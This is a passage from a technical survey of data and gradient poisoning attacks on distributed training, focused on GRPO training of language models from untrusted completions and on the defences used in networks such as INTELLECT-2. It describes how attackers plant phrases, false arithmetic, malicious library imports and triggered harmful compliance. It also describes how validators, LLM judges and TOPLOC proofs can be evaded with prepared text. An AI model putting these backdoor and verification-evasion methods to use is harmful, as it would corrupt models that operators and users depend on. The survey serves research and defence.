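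Bouaziz and colleagues also varied which images the attacker could submit. The attack was strongest when pixels could take any value, weaker when they had to form a valid image, and weakest when the image also had to be very close to a real photograph. This is partly because the gradient of a network's first layer is proportional to its input, so limiting pixel values also limits the gradient's length. Stopping training at the best validation accuracy reduced the harm further. The experiments were limited to small models because the attacker has to solve a new optimisation problem at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

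### Attackers who can change only labels

An attacker may not need to design images. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied an attacker that receives ordinary training examples and can only change some of their labels. It sees the model's weights and the honest gradients, and chooses new label changes each round.

In a simple linear classifier, an example's gradient strengthens the link between its features and the labelled class, and weakens the links to the other classes. Changing the label strengthens the link to a different class instead. The attacker calculates how far each possible change would turn the combined gradient away from the honest one, then makes the most damaging changes its budget allows. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that under plain averaging, no other choice of labels turns the gradient further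 in that round. The proof doesn't cover a whole training run.

The experiments used CIFAR10 and handwritten digits. Changing 5% of the labels was enough to lower accuracy or make training unstable, and changes selected by the attack generally did more damage than the same number of random ones. For a fixed number of changes, the attack was often stronger when the attacker could choose from more examples. For instance, an attacker who can access half the data and changes a tenth of those labels has more good options than one who can access a tenth of the data and changes half, although both alter 5% of all labels.

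The attack also worked on a two-layer network when the server used the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, doing nearly as much damage as Baruch and colleagues' gradient attack. But the gradient attack in this comparison always used a shift of three standard deviations, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues tuned the shift to the aggregation rule, so a stronger gradient attacker might have widened the gap. The comparison also matched the share of changed labels to the share of malicious workers. An attacker who changes only some of its labels has access to a larger share of the data than the share it changes.

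A false reward in a trajectory is the nearest equivalent of a false label, so these results apply best to networks where workers report their own rewards or supply the answer key.

### Large federations of phones

Both of these attackers took part in every step. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an attacker in a federation of phones gets far fewer chances. Leading attacks of the time assumed control of up to 25% of the participants, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. They argued that an attacker might realistically corrupt the data on 0.1% of phones. They put the limit for gradient attacks at 0.01%, because these require breaking into the phone's software.

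They tested both kinds of attack on overall accuracy with plain averaging. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters and Purchase of shopping records.

| Task | No attack | Data attack by 0.1% of clients | Gradient attack by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

By these figures, the gradient attack did more damage with a tenth as many clients. But the figures come from the paper's introduction, and in its detailed results for FEMNIST the data attack did more damage, with a loss of about 5 points compared with about 2 for the gradient attack. It is therefore unclear from the paper which attack was worse on that task. The attackers also differed in more than what they sent. The data attackers changed their labels once, before training, and never saw the model, while the gradient attackers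 saw the weights whenever the server selected them.

The gradient attack caused only small losses mostly because the server rarely selected an attacker. FEMNIST had 34,000 clients, and the server chose 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. With 0.01% of clients malicious, about three in total, the server would select an attacker about 2.5 times per run. The first selection would come after about 200 rounds on average, and 8% of runs would never include an attacker. Once selected, the attacker sent an enormous vector that ended all further learning. But Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model destroyed in round 400 kept its score from before the attack. A worker in a trajectory network wouldn't have to wait for selection, since it may contribute to almost every step.

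Simple defences worked well at these attack rates. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack caused a loss of more than about 1 point. Norm bounding needs the least computation of the three and protected the model about as well as the others. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with gradient attackers making up 0.1% of clients, the model lost nothing under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and less than 5 points under norm bounding.

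Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data attackers produced larger and more harmful updates when they used more mislabelled data. An honest FEMNIST client had about 20 images and, with batches of ten and five passes through the data, took about 10 training steps before sending an update. Each data attacker used 20,000 mislabelled images, enough for about 10,000 steps. They found that limiting each client's data was therefore an effective defence. When no client could use more than 100 times the average amount, the attack caused negligible losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR10 with up to 1% of clients malicious, even under plain averaging.

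Volume could have this effect because, in federated learning, even a data attacker computes its gradient on its own machine. It runs the normal training program on false data, and the server can't count the examples. In a trajectory-only system, the trainer runs every training step itself and decides how many of a worker's completions to use in each. A worker with a thousand times as much text can't cause a thousand times as many steps unless the trainer accepts it all.

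### Backdoors from data alone

In targeted attacks, the gap between data attacks and gradient attacks is large when the attacker has little time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement, which scales up the attacker's submission, with training on poisoned examples and submitting the result unscaled. One of their backdoors made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. A single scaled submission planted such a backdoor almost perfectly, but a single unscaled one did not plant it at all.

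Over 100 rounds, a data attacker could match model replacement by controlling more machines. On CIFAR10, it needed 20% of the participants to match what replacement achieved with 1%. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, replacement needed only eight to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper gives two different figures for the data attack: 400 participants in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another. These are 50 and 250 times as many as replacement needed. The data attack also became much weaker when the server averaged more participants in each round, while replacement didn't.

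One type of backdoor failed without scaling. It was meant to make the model label any image with a certain pixel pattern as a bird. After the data attack, the model labeled 10% of such images as birds, the same as chance.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) got much better results from data alone by choosing rarer inputs. The attack taught a CIFAR10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The original dataset contains no pictures of these planes, so honest participants had no data that would correct the error. The attacker took part in one round in ten and mixed the mislabelled planes with ordinary images. The attack was weak when the mix contained too few planes and when it contained only planes. Wang and colleagues think earlier data attacks failed because they used too few rare examples.

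The attack weakened when honest participants also had correctly labeled pictures of the planes, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of those pictures. It worked better on larger networks. An attacker who took part less often needed more time but could still plant the backdoor if training lasted long enough.

The data attack got past norm bounding and an aggregation rule based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all submissions). Krum stopped it, and Multi-Krum stopped it on images but not when classifying the sentiment of tweets. Gradient attackers who limited the length of their updates got past all these defences. Training on the poisoned mixture usually produced a long update, and a data attacker who ran the normal program couldn't shorten it.

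Bouaziz and colleagues' poisoned images, by contrast, usually got past Multi-Krum, probably because the attacker redesigned them at every step to produce gradients resembling honest ones. Wang and colleagues' attacker prepared one dataset and let the training program determine the update. A trajectory worker can also respond to every new version of the policy, so Krum's success against a fixed dataset isn't strong evidence that it would stop such a worker.

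While protecting the model, Krum also rejected every update from honest clients with correctly labelled pictures of the Southwest planes. In another test, it rejected the updates of an honest client with 588 pictures of planes from a different airline, and the final model was poor at recognising those planes.

### Small policies

In reinforcement learning, a malicious worker can corrupt its data by taking bad actions. Fang and colleagues tested this on small policies trained by 30 agents, nine of them malicious. In Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns one point per time step, up to 500. Inverted Pendulum is a similar task with a continuously variable force and a maximum of 1,000 points. In Lunar Lander, the policy must land a spacecraft.

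In the data attack, the malicious agents chose random actions, then computed their gradients normally. This required no design or knowledge of the model, but it was enough to defeat the trimmed mean, one of the standard robust rules. On Inverted Pendulum, the reward was only 152.7 with the random agents and the trimmed mean, compared with the full 1,000 points for plain averaging without attackers.

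Random actions were probably more harmful here than they would be in GRPO, because the agents didn't subtract a baseline from the reward and Inverted Pendulum gives points for every step that the pole stays up. Even a poor trajectory therefore got a positive weight, and the update made its actions more likely. GRPO would give a trajectory with a below-average reward a negative advantage.

The other feature is the continuous action. The policy for Inverted Pendulum draws its force from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the mean is

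$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

which grows without limit as the action $a$ moves away from the mean. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, an action 0.1 from the mean gives a gradient of 10, and one at a distance of 1 gives 100. For a token, by contrast, softmax limits the gradient at the scores to about 1.41, however unlikely the token is.

FedPG-BR, a more sophisticated rule that Fan and colleagues designed in 2021 for federated reinforcement learning, resisted the random agents much better. The server finds a median of the submitted updates and rejects any that differ too much from it in direction or length. It also runs the policy to collect a few trajectories of its own, and combines the resulting gradient with the accepted updates.

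Of the attacks that Fang and colleagues tried, only the Normalized attack, a gradient attack of their own, did serious damage to FedPG-BR on all three tasks. It tries to turn the aggregate by the largest possible angle. Earlier gradient attacks tried to move the aggregate as far as possible, which does little harm if the result is a longer step in the right direction. The Normalized attack searches for the best direction for the malicious updates, then for the best length, and tests each candidate against the server's aggregation rule.

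On Cart Pole, this attack cut FedPG-BR's reward from 500 to 101.4. When the attacker could see only its own agents' updates, the reward still fell to 242.6, which means much of the damage didn't require seeing the other agents' updates. On Lunar Lander with the coordinate-wise median, the attack cut the reward from 219.3 to −33.3. The attack also worked when it began halfway through training.

These experiments show that gradient attackers can defeat a rule that withstands random actions. They don't show that FedPG-BR is safe from data attacks in general, because nobody optimised the bad trajectories. The malicious agents could have searched for actions whose gradients steered the aggregate, as Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker did with images.

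Fang and colleagues' own defence trains five policies on separate groups of agents. In tasks with a few discrete actions, the policies vote on each action, and in tasks with continuous actions, the system takes the geometric median of their choices. With FedPG-BR in each group, the defence restored the Cart Pole reward to 500 under the Normalized attack. The experiment had nine malicious agents, but the formal guarantee for voting covers at most two, even if all five policies agree without an attack. The defence also requires training and running several policies instead of one, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

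### Why the gap varies

Much of the variation comes from the attacker's share of the messages. Suppose the honest messages have an average gradient of length 1 and the attacker supplies a share $\alpha$ of all messages. To cancel the honest gradient under plain averaging, the attacker's average gradient must point the opposite way with length

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The attacker needs messages 99 times the honest length if it sends 1% of them, 9 times if it sends 10%, and about 2.3 times if it sends 30%, the share in Fang and colleagues' experiments. A gradient attacker can send messages of any of these lengths, so its share hardly matters. A data attacker may easily find examples whose gradients are 2.3 times the honest length but none whose gradients are 99 times as long, so the gap between the two attackers is widest when the attacker is a small minority. In a toy problem with two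 inputs, Bouaziz and colleagues brought a trained network close to chance accuracy in a single step by adding one mislabelled point, repeated until it made up 10% of the data.

The length an attacker's gradients need is relative to the average honest gradient, which is often much shorter than the individual gradients because they partly cancel each other out. If the average is a tenth as long as a typical individual gradient, an attacker who sends 10% of the messages can cancel it with gradients of ordinary length, provided they all point in the opposite direction. This becomes easier as training converges and the honest average shrinks.

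The effect of a long gradient depends on the optimiser and the aggregation rule. SGD takes steps proportional to the gradient's length, which let the data attacker make training diverge with 1% of the batch. Adam removes much of this advantage, but it acts only after the trainer has combined the messages, so a gradient attacker can still outweigh everyone else. Adam therefore widened the gap between the two attacks in Bouaziz and colleagues' first network. Norm bounding narrows the gap by removing the gradient attacker's main advantage.

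Under the median and the trimmed mean, both kinds of attacker do best with small shifts that look like honest variation, and false labels can produce such shifts. This may be why label flipping came close to a gradient attack under these rules. A gradient attacker still has an advantage because it can test many candidate vectors against the rule and submit exactly the one that works, as the Normalized attack does.

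The gap between data and gradient attacks also depends on the attacker's goal. A backdoor for rare inputs meets little opposition, so a data attacker can build it up in small steps, and the gap is mainly in the number of rounds or machines it needs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 federated attacks and 17 defences, point out that most gradient attacks aim at overall performance while data attacks typically have a specific target. They also criticise earlier studies for testing defences against only one of these groups, since a defence that works against one can fail against the other. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, norm bounding kept overall accuracy almost intact but didn't stop mislabelled pictures of Southwest planes from planting a backdoor.

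## Experiments on language models trained from untrusted completions

The most successful attackers of classifiers and small policies computed what to send, either by designing images or by searching for vectors that changed the direction of the combined gradient. Language models have been easier to influence. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) described the first attacks on GRPO training in which machines share only completions. In three of its four attacks, the attacker prepared its text in advance and never computed a gradient.

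Four machines trained copies of Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. The attack on code used a coding version of the same model, which solved maths problems by writing short programs. One of the four machines was malicious and supplied 25% of the completions. At each step, every honest machine scored the completions from all four and updated its own copy of the model. A completion earned a reward of 1 if it gave the right answer in the right place and 0 otherwise.

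The attacker had a worked solution to every problem and edited each one to include the behaviour it wanted, keeping the final answer correct. Each experiment lasted 100 steps, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The attack success rate is the share of the honest models' completions that showed the behaviour.

### Four attacks

The attacks differed in their goals and in whether the attacker wrote 3 of the 12 completions to every shared prompt (horizontal training) or whole groups of completions for problems it chose (vertical training).

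| Attacker's goal | Division of prompts | Result in honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase at the start of the reasoning | Shared prompts | Nearly 100% of completions within about 40 steps |
| Make the model calculate that 2 and 2 make 5 | Whole groups | About 90% |
| Make programs use the attacker's code library | Shared prompts | Just over 50% |
| Make answers longer | Whole groups | Length more than doubled |

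The inserted phrase was harmless and unrelated to the problems. In the first 15 steps, honest models often got a word or two wrong, then learned the exact wording. Blagoev and colleagues also taught honest models to begin every sentence with a string of nonsense words.

In the arithmetic attack, the attacker's solutions stated the false sum but then used the correct value, so the final answer was still right. Honest models didn't always return to the correct value. One of them calculated that 2 + 2 = 5, used the 5 in the next step and got the problem wrong. The honest models' accuracy fell significantly on unseen problems that involve this calculation. The attack's success rate levelled off at about 90%, partly because models sometimes made a different mistake, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which didn't count as a success.

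The code attack had the lowest success rate, but the definition of success was strict. Many programs didn't need any of the library's four basic operations, and some called a function that the library didn't contain. Blagoev and colleagues counted a program as a failure even if it imported the library but never used it. Importing a Python library runs code from it, so a malicious owner could also do harm through some of these failures.

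To make answers longer, the attacker drew 80 completions to each question from the policy itself and submitted the longest one that earned the full reward, a form of best-of-N selection. The prompt and completion together could have at most 1,024 tokens. Raising this limit to 1,280 or 1,536 didn't make the answers much longer.

During training, the code attack significantly lowered the honest models' rewards, and the phrase attack lowered them slightly. An operator might notice the larger drop but couldn't determine its cause from the rewards alone.

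### One score for every token

Blagoev and colleagues trace all four attacks to the fact that GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage. If the reward checks only the final answer, the trainer reinforces everything else in a correct completion too.

Suppose three of the 12 completions in a group come from the attacker, and all three are correct and contain the phrase. Of the nine honest completions, three are correct and six are wrong. Half the group is correct, so each correct completion has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The completions with the phrase have a total advantage of +3, while those with an ordinary opening have a total of −3. The phrase did nothing to help solve the problem, but GRPO reinforces it because it appears only in the attacker's completions, which are always correct.

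Some trainers reward individual steps of a solution as well as the answer. Blagoev and colleagues argue that this wouldn't stop the attacks, because such rewards still depend on particular features and don't evaluate every word. In a blog post about an earlier version of the work, they proposed scoring each token, so that the trainer could penalise an inserted phrase and still reward the reasoning around it. In the later paper, they call this impractical because it would need a model that already performs the task well and can judge it token by token.

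A KL penalty toward the original model gave little protection against the phrase attack, and the form of the penalty in *DeepSeekMath* suggests why. It acts like an extra advantage on each token of

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's probability under the original model. However common a token becomes, this term can't fall below $-\beta$. In the example above, each token of the phrase has an advantage of +1 in the attacker's completions. While the phrase is still rare in honest completions, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 removes at most a tenth of the push. A much larger weight would resist the phrase better, but it would also resist what the honest completions are trying to teach.

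### Fewer attackers, larger models and hidden answers

The phrase attack on shared prompts failed when the attacker wrote a very small share of the completions. The arithmetic attack, in which each machine wrote whole groups, lost very little of its effect at lower shares. Blagoev and colleagues conclude that training is easier to attack when each machine writes whole groups, because the attacker's completions are then compared only with each other.

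The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two tests also had different goals. The phrase attack has to replace the usual opening of every answer. The false sum in the arithmetic attack matters only in problems that involve it, so the attacker chose such problems, while few of the honest groups would have contained the calculation and corrected it. This may be why the arithmetic attack needed fewer completions, and a backdoor with a rare trigger needs fewer for the same reason.

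Under the formula for a group's combined weight, writing whole groups isn't generally better either. An attacker that writes whole groups for a quarter of the prompts has a combined weight of at most 0.5 in each, or 0.125 averaged over all prompts. If it instead writes a quarter of every group and 40% of honest completions succeed, its average weight is 0.23. Whole groups become the better choice only once about 73% of honest completions succeed. Blagoev and colleagues repeated every attack except the arithmetic one with the other division of prompts. The phrase and code attacks worked about equally well both ways, but the lengthening attack was much stronger with shared prompts, which agrees with this calculation.

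When the four attacks were repeated on models with 3 billion parameters, success rates passed 50% after about 20 steps. Most attacks took longer than on the smaller models, as expected if the attacker's completions get smaller advantages when the model is better. The code attack did no better than on the smaller models, but the lengthening attack was much more effective, perhaps because larger models can write longer chains of reasoning.

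The phrase and lengthening attacks worked just as well when the trainer kept the answers secret to stop workers from checking their completions before submitting them. The attacker generated several solutions to each problem, took the most common answer as its best guess and submitted a modified completion with that answer. These guesses become more accurate as training improves the policy. But the test used problems that the model could learn to solve quickly. On problems where the most common answer is usually wrong, the attacker's completions would fail and the trainer would push the policy away from them. An attacker with access to a stronger model could avoid this by using that model's answers.

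### Checking token probabilities

Blagoev and colleagues' first defence tests whether the policy could have written a completion. In their experiments, honest machines sampled each token from the 50 that the policy considered most likely. A machine that receives a completion can run its own copy of the policy over the text and reject the completion if any token falls outside the top 50. This takes one pass through the model, which is much faster than generating the text.

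The check stopped the phrase and code attacks, which included tokens that the policy would not have chosen. It didn't stop the lengthening attack, because the policy had written all of those completions. The arithmetic attack also succeeded, since 5 is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". In the earlier version of the work, the check caught about 20% of the completions with false arithmetic.

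The check tests only whether each token was possible. If the policy gives a token a probability of 1%, an honest worker writes it about once in a hundred opportunities, but an attacker can write it every time and still pass. To tell them apart, the trainer would have to compare how often each worker chooses unlikely tokens over many completions.

The receiving machine also needs the same weights as the sender, so the check can't be used in networks such as SAPO, where participants may train different models. A central trainer has the right weights, but its workers may be a few steps behind or run the model at a different precision, and an honest worker's token could then fall just outside the top 50. The experiments kept all the machines on the same model, so they don't show how often this would happen. If a trainer lets workers sample from the whole vocabulary, the check has no natural cut-off.

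Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter check for machines that can reproduce each other's calculations exactly. If everyone knew the random seed behind a completion, another machine could generate it again and reject the original if the two differed. They didn't build or test this.

### A second model as judge

The other defence uses a separate language model with 14 billion parameters to check the content of each completion. The model writes a short criticism and decides whether the completion contains errors or irrelevant material. Completions it rejects receive a reward of zero.

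This stopped the phrase and code attacks completely. The arithmetic attack succeeded until about step 50, after which the honest models unlearned the false sum. The lengthening attack was unaffected because its completions were correct and relevant, but longer than necessary. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task.

A separate test measured how often different judges accepted completions from two attacks, using 100 completions per attack and four attempts per completion. It also included correct solutions from the GSM8K dataset.

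| Judge | False arithmetic accepted | Inserted phrase accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, gives only a decision | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

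The judge that caught the most inserted phrases also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. In GRPO, counting these solutions as failures does more harm than discarding them. Suppose all 12 completions in a group are honest and eight are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +0.71. If the judge rejects two of the eight, six successes remain. The two rejected completions then have an advantage of −1, so the trainer pushes the policy away from correct reasoning.

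A larger judge wasn't always better. The 32-billion-parameter judge accepted nearly all the honest solutions and almost none of the false arithmetic, but it also accepted 37% of the completions with an inserted phrase. Blagoev and colleagues think it focused on the mathematics and ignored the irrelevant text. They also suggest that a 14-billion-parameter judge would be enough for a policy of any size. Their evidence comes from simple problems and 1.5-billion-parameter policies, so this suggestion may not hold for research-level mathematics or long programs.

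It is not obvious why the arithmetic attack worked for 50 steps against a judge that accepted only 1.54% of such completions. GRPO's scaling may have contributed. If the judge accepts one completion in a group of 12 and the other 11 score zero, the accepted one has an advantage of 3.32, the maximum for a group of that size. Rare mistakes by the judge therefore have a disproportionate effect. The later recovery is easier to explain, since honest models that had learned the false sum wrote it in their own completions, where both the judge and wrong final answers counted against it.

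Replacing the separate judge with the policy itself failed. Early in training, the policy could rarely produce a clear decision. Later it accepted everything, because GRPO rewarded it for solving problems and never for judging correctly.

None of the four attacks was designed to get past a defence. Blagoev and colleagues point out that an attacker might add text that persuades the judge to approve a completion, but they leave this to later work. The results therefore show which simple attacks the defences stop, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

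### From equal machines to a central trainer

These experiments had no central trainer. Instead, each honest machine trained its own copy of the same weights on the same pool. A single trainer could have replaced them without changing what the attacker could do, so the results are good evidence that an attacker can plant a behaviour through completions alone.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how quickly an attacker could do so in a large network, because most of the settings favoured the attacker. It wrote a quarter of the completions and faced no ratio clipping. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$, about 67 times the rate Jaghouar and colleagues used for INTELLECT-2.

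The learning rates give a rough estimate of how much longer the phrase attack would take on INTELLECT-2. With Adam, a weight that always moved in the same direction at the full rate would change by about $8\times10^{-4}$ over the attack's 40 steps. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per step at $3\times10^{-7}$, so the same weight would change by $2.4\times10^{-6}$ per step and would need about 333 steps to move as far, or about five days at 22 minutes per step. If the time needed is inversely proportional to the attacker's share of the completions, a worker with 1% would need about four months. If discarding groups with equal rewards raised that worker's share of the batch from 1% to 3.3%, the time would fall to about 39 days.

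Jaghouar and colleagues finished all their training runs within two weeks. By this estimate, an attacker with a quarter of the completions would have had enough time, but one with 1% would not. The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. A small change to every weight usually affects a large model's behaviour more than a small model's, so the attack could be faster than estimated. More accurate honest completions would slow it down.

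Ratio clipping would probably have made less difference than the learning rate. The usual clipping limit lets a very rare three-token phrase become common in about 24 steps, so clipping could delay the phrase attack but would not keep it from succeeding within 100 steps.

The design of the task also affects which attacks work. INTELLECT-2 assigned prompts by a random seed, so an attacker couldn't choose problems that involve adding 2 and 2. It could write the false sum only when such a problem came up, and honest workers would receive such problems just as often. INTELLECT-2 also penalised answers for missing a target length. If the target is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens loses 0.6 from its reward, and in a group of correct answers the longest would usually score worst. If the trainer calculates this reward itself, submitting lengthened answers would usually train the policy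 away from long answers. The length penalty doesn't protect against an inserted phrase.

### Poisoned prompts

An attacker can also influence the policy without writing any completions. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned problems to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science and programming tasks. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The policy wrote every completion itself, and the trainer calculated every reward honestly.

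Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, so that the policy was more likely to earn the reward by complying than by refusing. Safety training makes harmful replies rare but doesn't eliminate them. When the policy did comply, GRPO reinforced the reply. The prompts also contained a trigger, so the policy learned to comply when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved much as before.

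On mathematics, the share of triggered requests that produced a harmful reply rose by between 49 and 67 percentage points, depending on the model. In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, it rose from 10.1% to 64.3%. The model still improved at mathematics about as much as one trained on clean data. The attack had nearly the same effect whether the 200 poisoned problems were used alone or mixed with thousands of clean ones.

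Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of Blagoev and colleagues', and a poisoned share of about 2%, so an attack can succeed even when both are low. But their model already showed the behaviour occasionally, and the prompts encouraged it, so the policy had much less to learn than if the target had been an arbitrary phrase. Their trainer also used the usual ratio-clipping limits.

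This attack matters for networks in which workers supply their own questions, as in SAPO. Checking that the policy wrote a completion would not detect the attack, because the policy did write it. A network can prevent this attack by having the trainer select all the prompts from a trusted dataset.

### An attacker inside the model

In another form of distributed training, called pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few layers of the model, known as a stage, and passes its results to the next machine. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls one stage. They divided a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four stages, gave the attacker the second, and trained the model on example conversations about finance. The attacker never saw the prompts or completions as text, only the numbers passing between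 layers, but could change the weights of its own stage freely.

Before the shared training began, the attacker trained only the second stage of the same starting model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared. During the shared training, it added the resulting change in weights to its stage in ten equal parts. This applies the idea of model replacement gradually, to a quarter of the layers.

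With the trigger, the final model answered 94% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for a model trained without the attack. The loss on the finance data was almost the same for both models, so an operator watching it would have seen nothing unusual. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, safety training removed the backdoor.

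The stage attacker could plant a behaviour that was unrelated to the training data and that no reward encouraged, which a worker who only answers the trainer's prompts can't do. It also didn't need the other machines to reinforce the behaviour, because it had written it into the weights itself.

Backdoors that enter through training data can be less durable than those inserted with access to the weights. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, attackers poisoned 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor then worked more than 90% of the time. Later training on clean human preference data reduced that rate to almost zero in all four models tested. The backdoor came back in the larger models when the attackers also poisoned 5% of the preference data. Ersoy and colleagues used different models and different later training, so comparing the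 two results doesn't show how much durability an attacker gains from access to the weights. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test whether their behaviours would survive further training by honest machines alone. An inserted phrase might last because it doesn't reduce the reward, while false arithmetic leads to wrong answers that training can correct.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared a trajectory attack with a gradient attack on the same language-model training run. The closest experiment is in *SENTINEL* (2026), which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model across 128 machines in a pipeline, with a quarter of the machines at each stage malicious. Some attackers corrupted the gradients passed backwards through the model, and others corrupted the activations, which are the intermediate results passed forwards. The paper concludes that activation attacks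 are as threatening as gradient attacks, although the effects of particular attacks differed considerably between the two. But an attacker who corrupts activations can send any numbers it likes, so this comparison doesn't show how much less damage an attacker could do if it could send only text.

If the four machines in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments had sent gradients to a server that averaged them and applied Adam, the malicious machine could have outweighed the honest ones and chosen the direction in which every weight moved. But with Adam's usual settings, even an enormous gradient moves a weight by only about three times the learning rate in one step, so the malicious machine would still have needed a number of steps to change the model substantially. It might therefore have been only modestly faster than one that plants a phrase in 40 steps by submitting completions. If the machines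 had sent full sets of weights for the server to average, the attacker could have multiplied its change by four and installed a model of its choice in a single round.

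## Deployed networks: what the trainer controls and what it checks

In the experiments of Blagoev and colleagues, honest machines without a defence trained on any completion that earned a reward, regardless of its source. A network open to strangers can check what workers submit before using it to update the policy. The company Prime Intellect described such checks in May 2025, after training INTELLECT-2 on completions from anyone who registered a suitable machine.

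Most of these checks target freeloaders, workers who want credit for computation they haven't done. Checks of this kind may not stop a saboteur, who may be willing to do all the required computation and more.

### From the prompt to the update

INTELLECT-2 trained on a trusted cluster and used trusted machines, called validators, to check submissions. Outside contributors only generated completions. To join, a contributor installed software that tested their machine and registered it on a shared ledger. A central program then invited the machine and assigned it work.

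At each step, the trainer sent the new weights (62 gigabytes) through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average. Each worker compared a checksum of its copy with the trainer's, so that a faulty download wouldn't make an honest worker look dishonest. It then calculated a seed:

$$\text{seed} = \text{address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}$$

The seed determined which problems the worker drew from the dataset, and a validator could repeat the draw. Jaghouar and colleagues did this to stop workers from picking easy problems or reusing ones they had already answered. A worker couldn't skip a problem within a step, because the count rose only when it submitted something.

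However, the formula contains nothing secret. A worker who knew the dataset and the sampling program could work out its assignments in advance and contribute only in steps that suited it. Someone with many addresses could look for one with useful assignments. How much this helps an attacker depends on how easily they can get new addresses.

Each worker uploaded a file containing its completions, proofs of computation, rewards and advantages. Calculating an advantage requires the whole group of completions to a problem, so each worker presumably generated all 16. This matches vertical training, except that the worker didn't choose the prompts.

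An entry on the ledger then alerted the validators. If a file failed their checks, the network rejected it, expelled the worker and took some of the worker's deposit, a penalty known in blockchain as "slashing". The trainer loaded the accepted files, computed the token probabilities itself and updated the policy once it had a full batch with non-zero advantages. In the run with shorter answers, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the weights had gone out. Checking usually took less than a minute, and the batch was full after about 22 minutes.

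### What the proof of computation establishes

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed the proof in *TOPLOC* for customers who pay a company to run a particular model and want evidence that it did. For each token it processes, a language model produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which it calculates the probabilities for the next token. Two machines that run the same model on the same text get nearly the same hidden states, but rarely identical ones, because different chips and programs round numbers differently.

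Rounding mostly disturbs small values, so a TOPLOC proof records only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. It encodes each set of 128 as a polynomial, which reduces the set to 258 bytes. The proof for a 32,000-token completion is about 258 kilobytes, roughly twice the size of the text.

To check a proof, the validator runs the policy over the finished text and compares the hidden states. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once while an honest worker has to generate them one at a time. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. The validator rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much.

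In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Using the wrong model produced at least 125, and adding hidden instructions to the prompt produced at least 67. The proof separated honest runs from altered ones with no errors.

Smaller changes to the model are harder to detect, and Ong and colleagues give a lightly fine-tuned model as an example. One step of INTELLECT-2 changed the policy by only eight small updates, so a worker using the previous step's weights might have passed the check. This would have done little harm, since training tolerated completions from a policy several steps old.

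Ong and colleagues note another limitation, which matters much more for sabotage. A company could write the text with a cheap model, run the expensive model over it once and build a valid proof from the resulting hidden states. The validator can't detect this, because it also runs the policy over finished text. The text could also come from a person, or from the policy with a phrase added afterwards. A worker could even generate the text with hidden instructions in the prompt, then run the policy over that text with the correct prompt to build a valid proof.

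A valid proof therefore shows that the hidden states belong to the right policy, prompt and text, but not that the policy wrote the text. An attacker with a prepared completion can also produce the proof with much less computation than it would take to generate an honest completion.

### How the worker chose its tokens

INTELLECT-2's validators also ran two tests on the text. One, the termination check, required a completion either to reach the maximum length or to finish with an end marker that had a probability above 0.1. Without this check, a worker could save computation by cutting its answers short. The check constrains only how the text ends, so a saboteur can pass it by finishing normally.

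The rule could also catch honest workers. If the policy gives the end marker a probability of 5% at some point in an answer, an honest worker that reaches that point will stop there one time in 20, and the validator will reject the result. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

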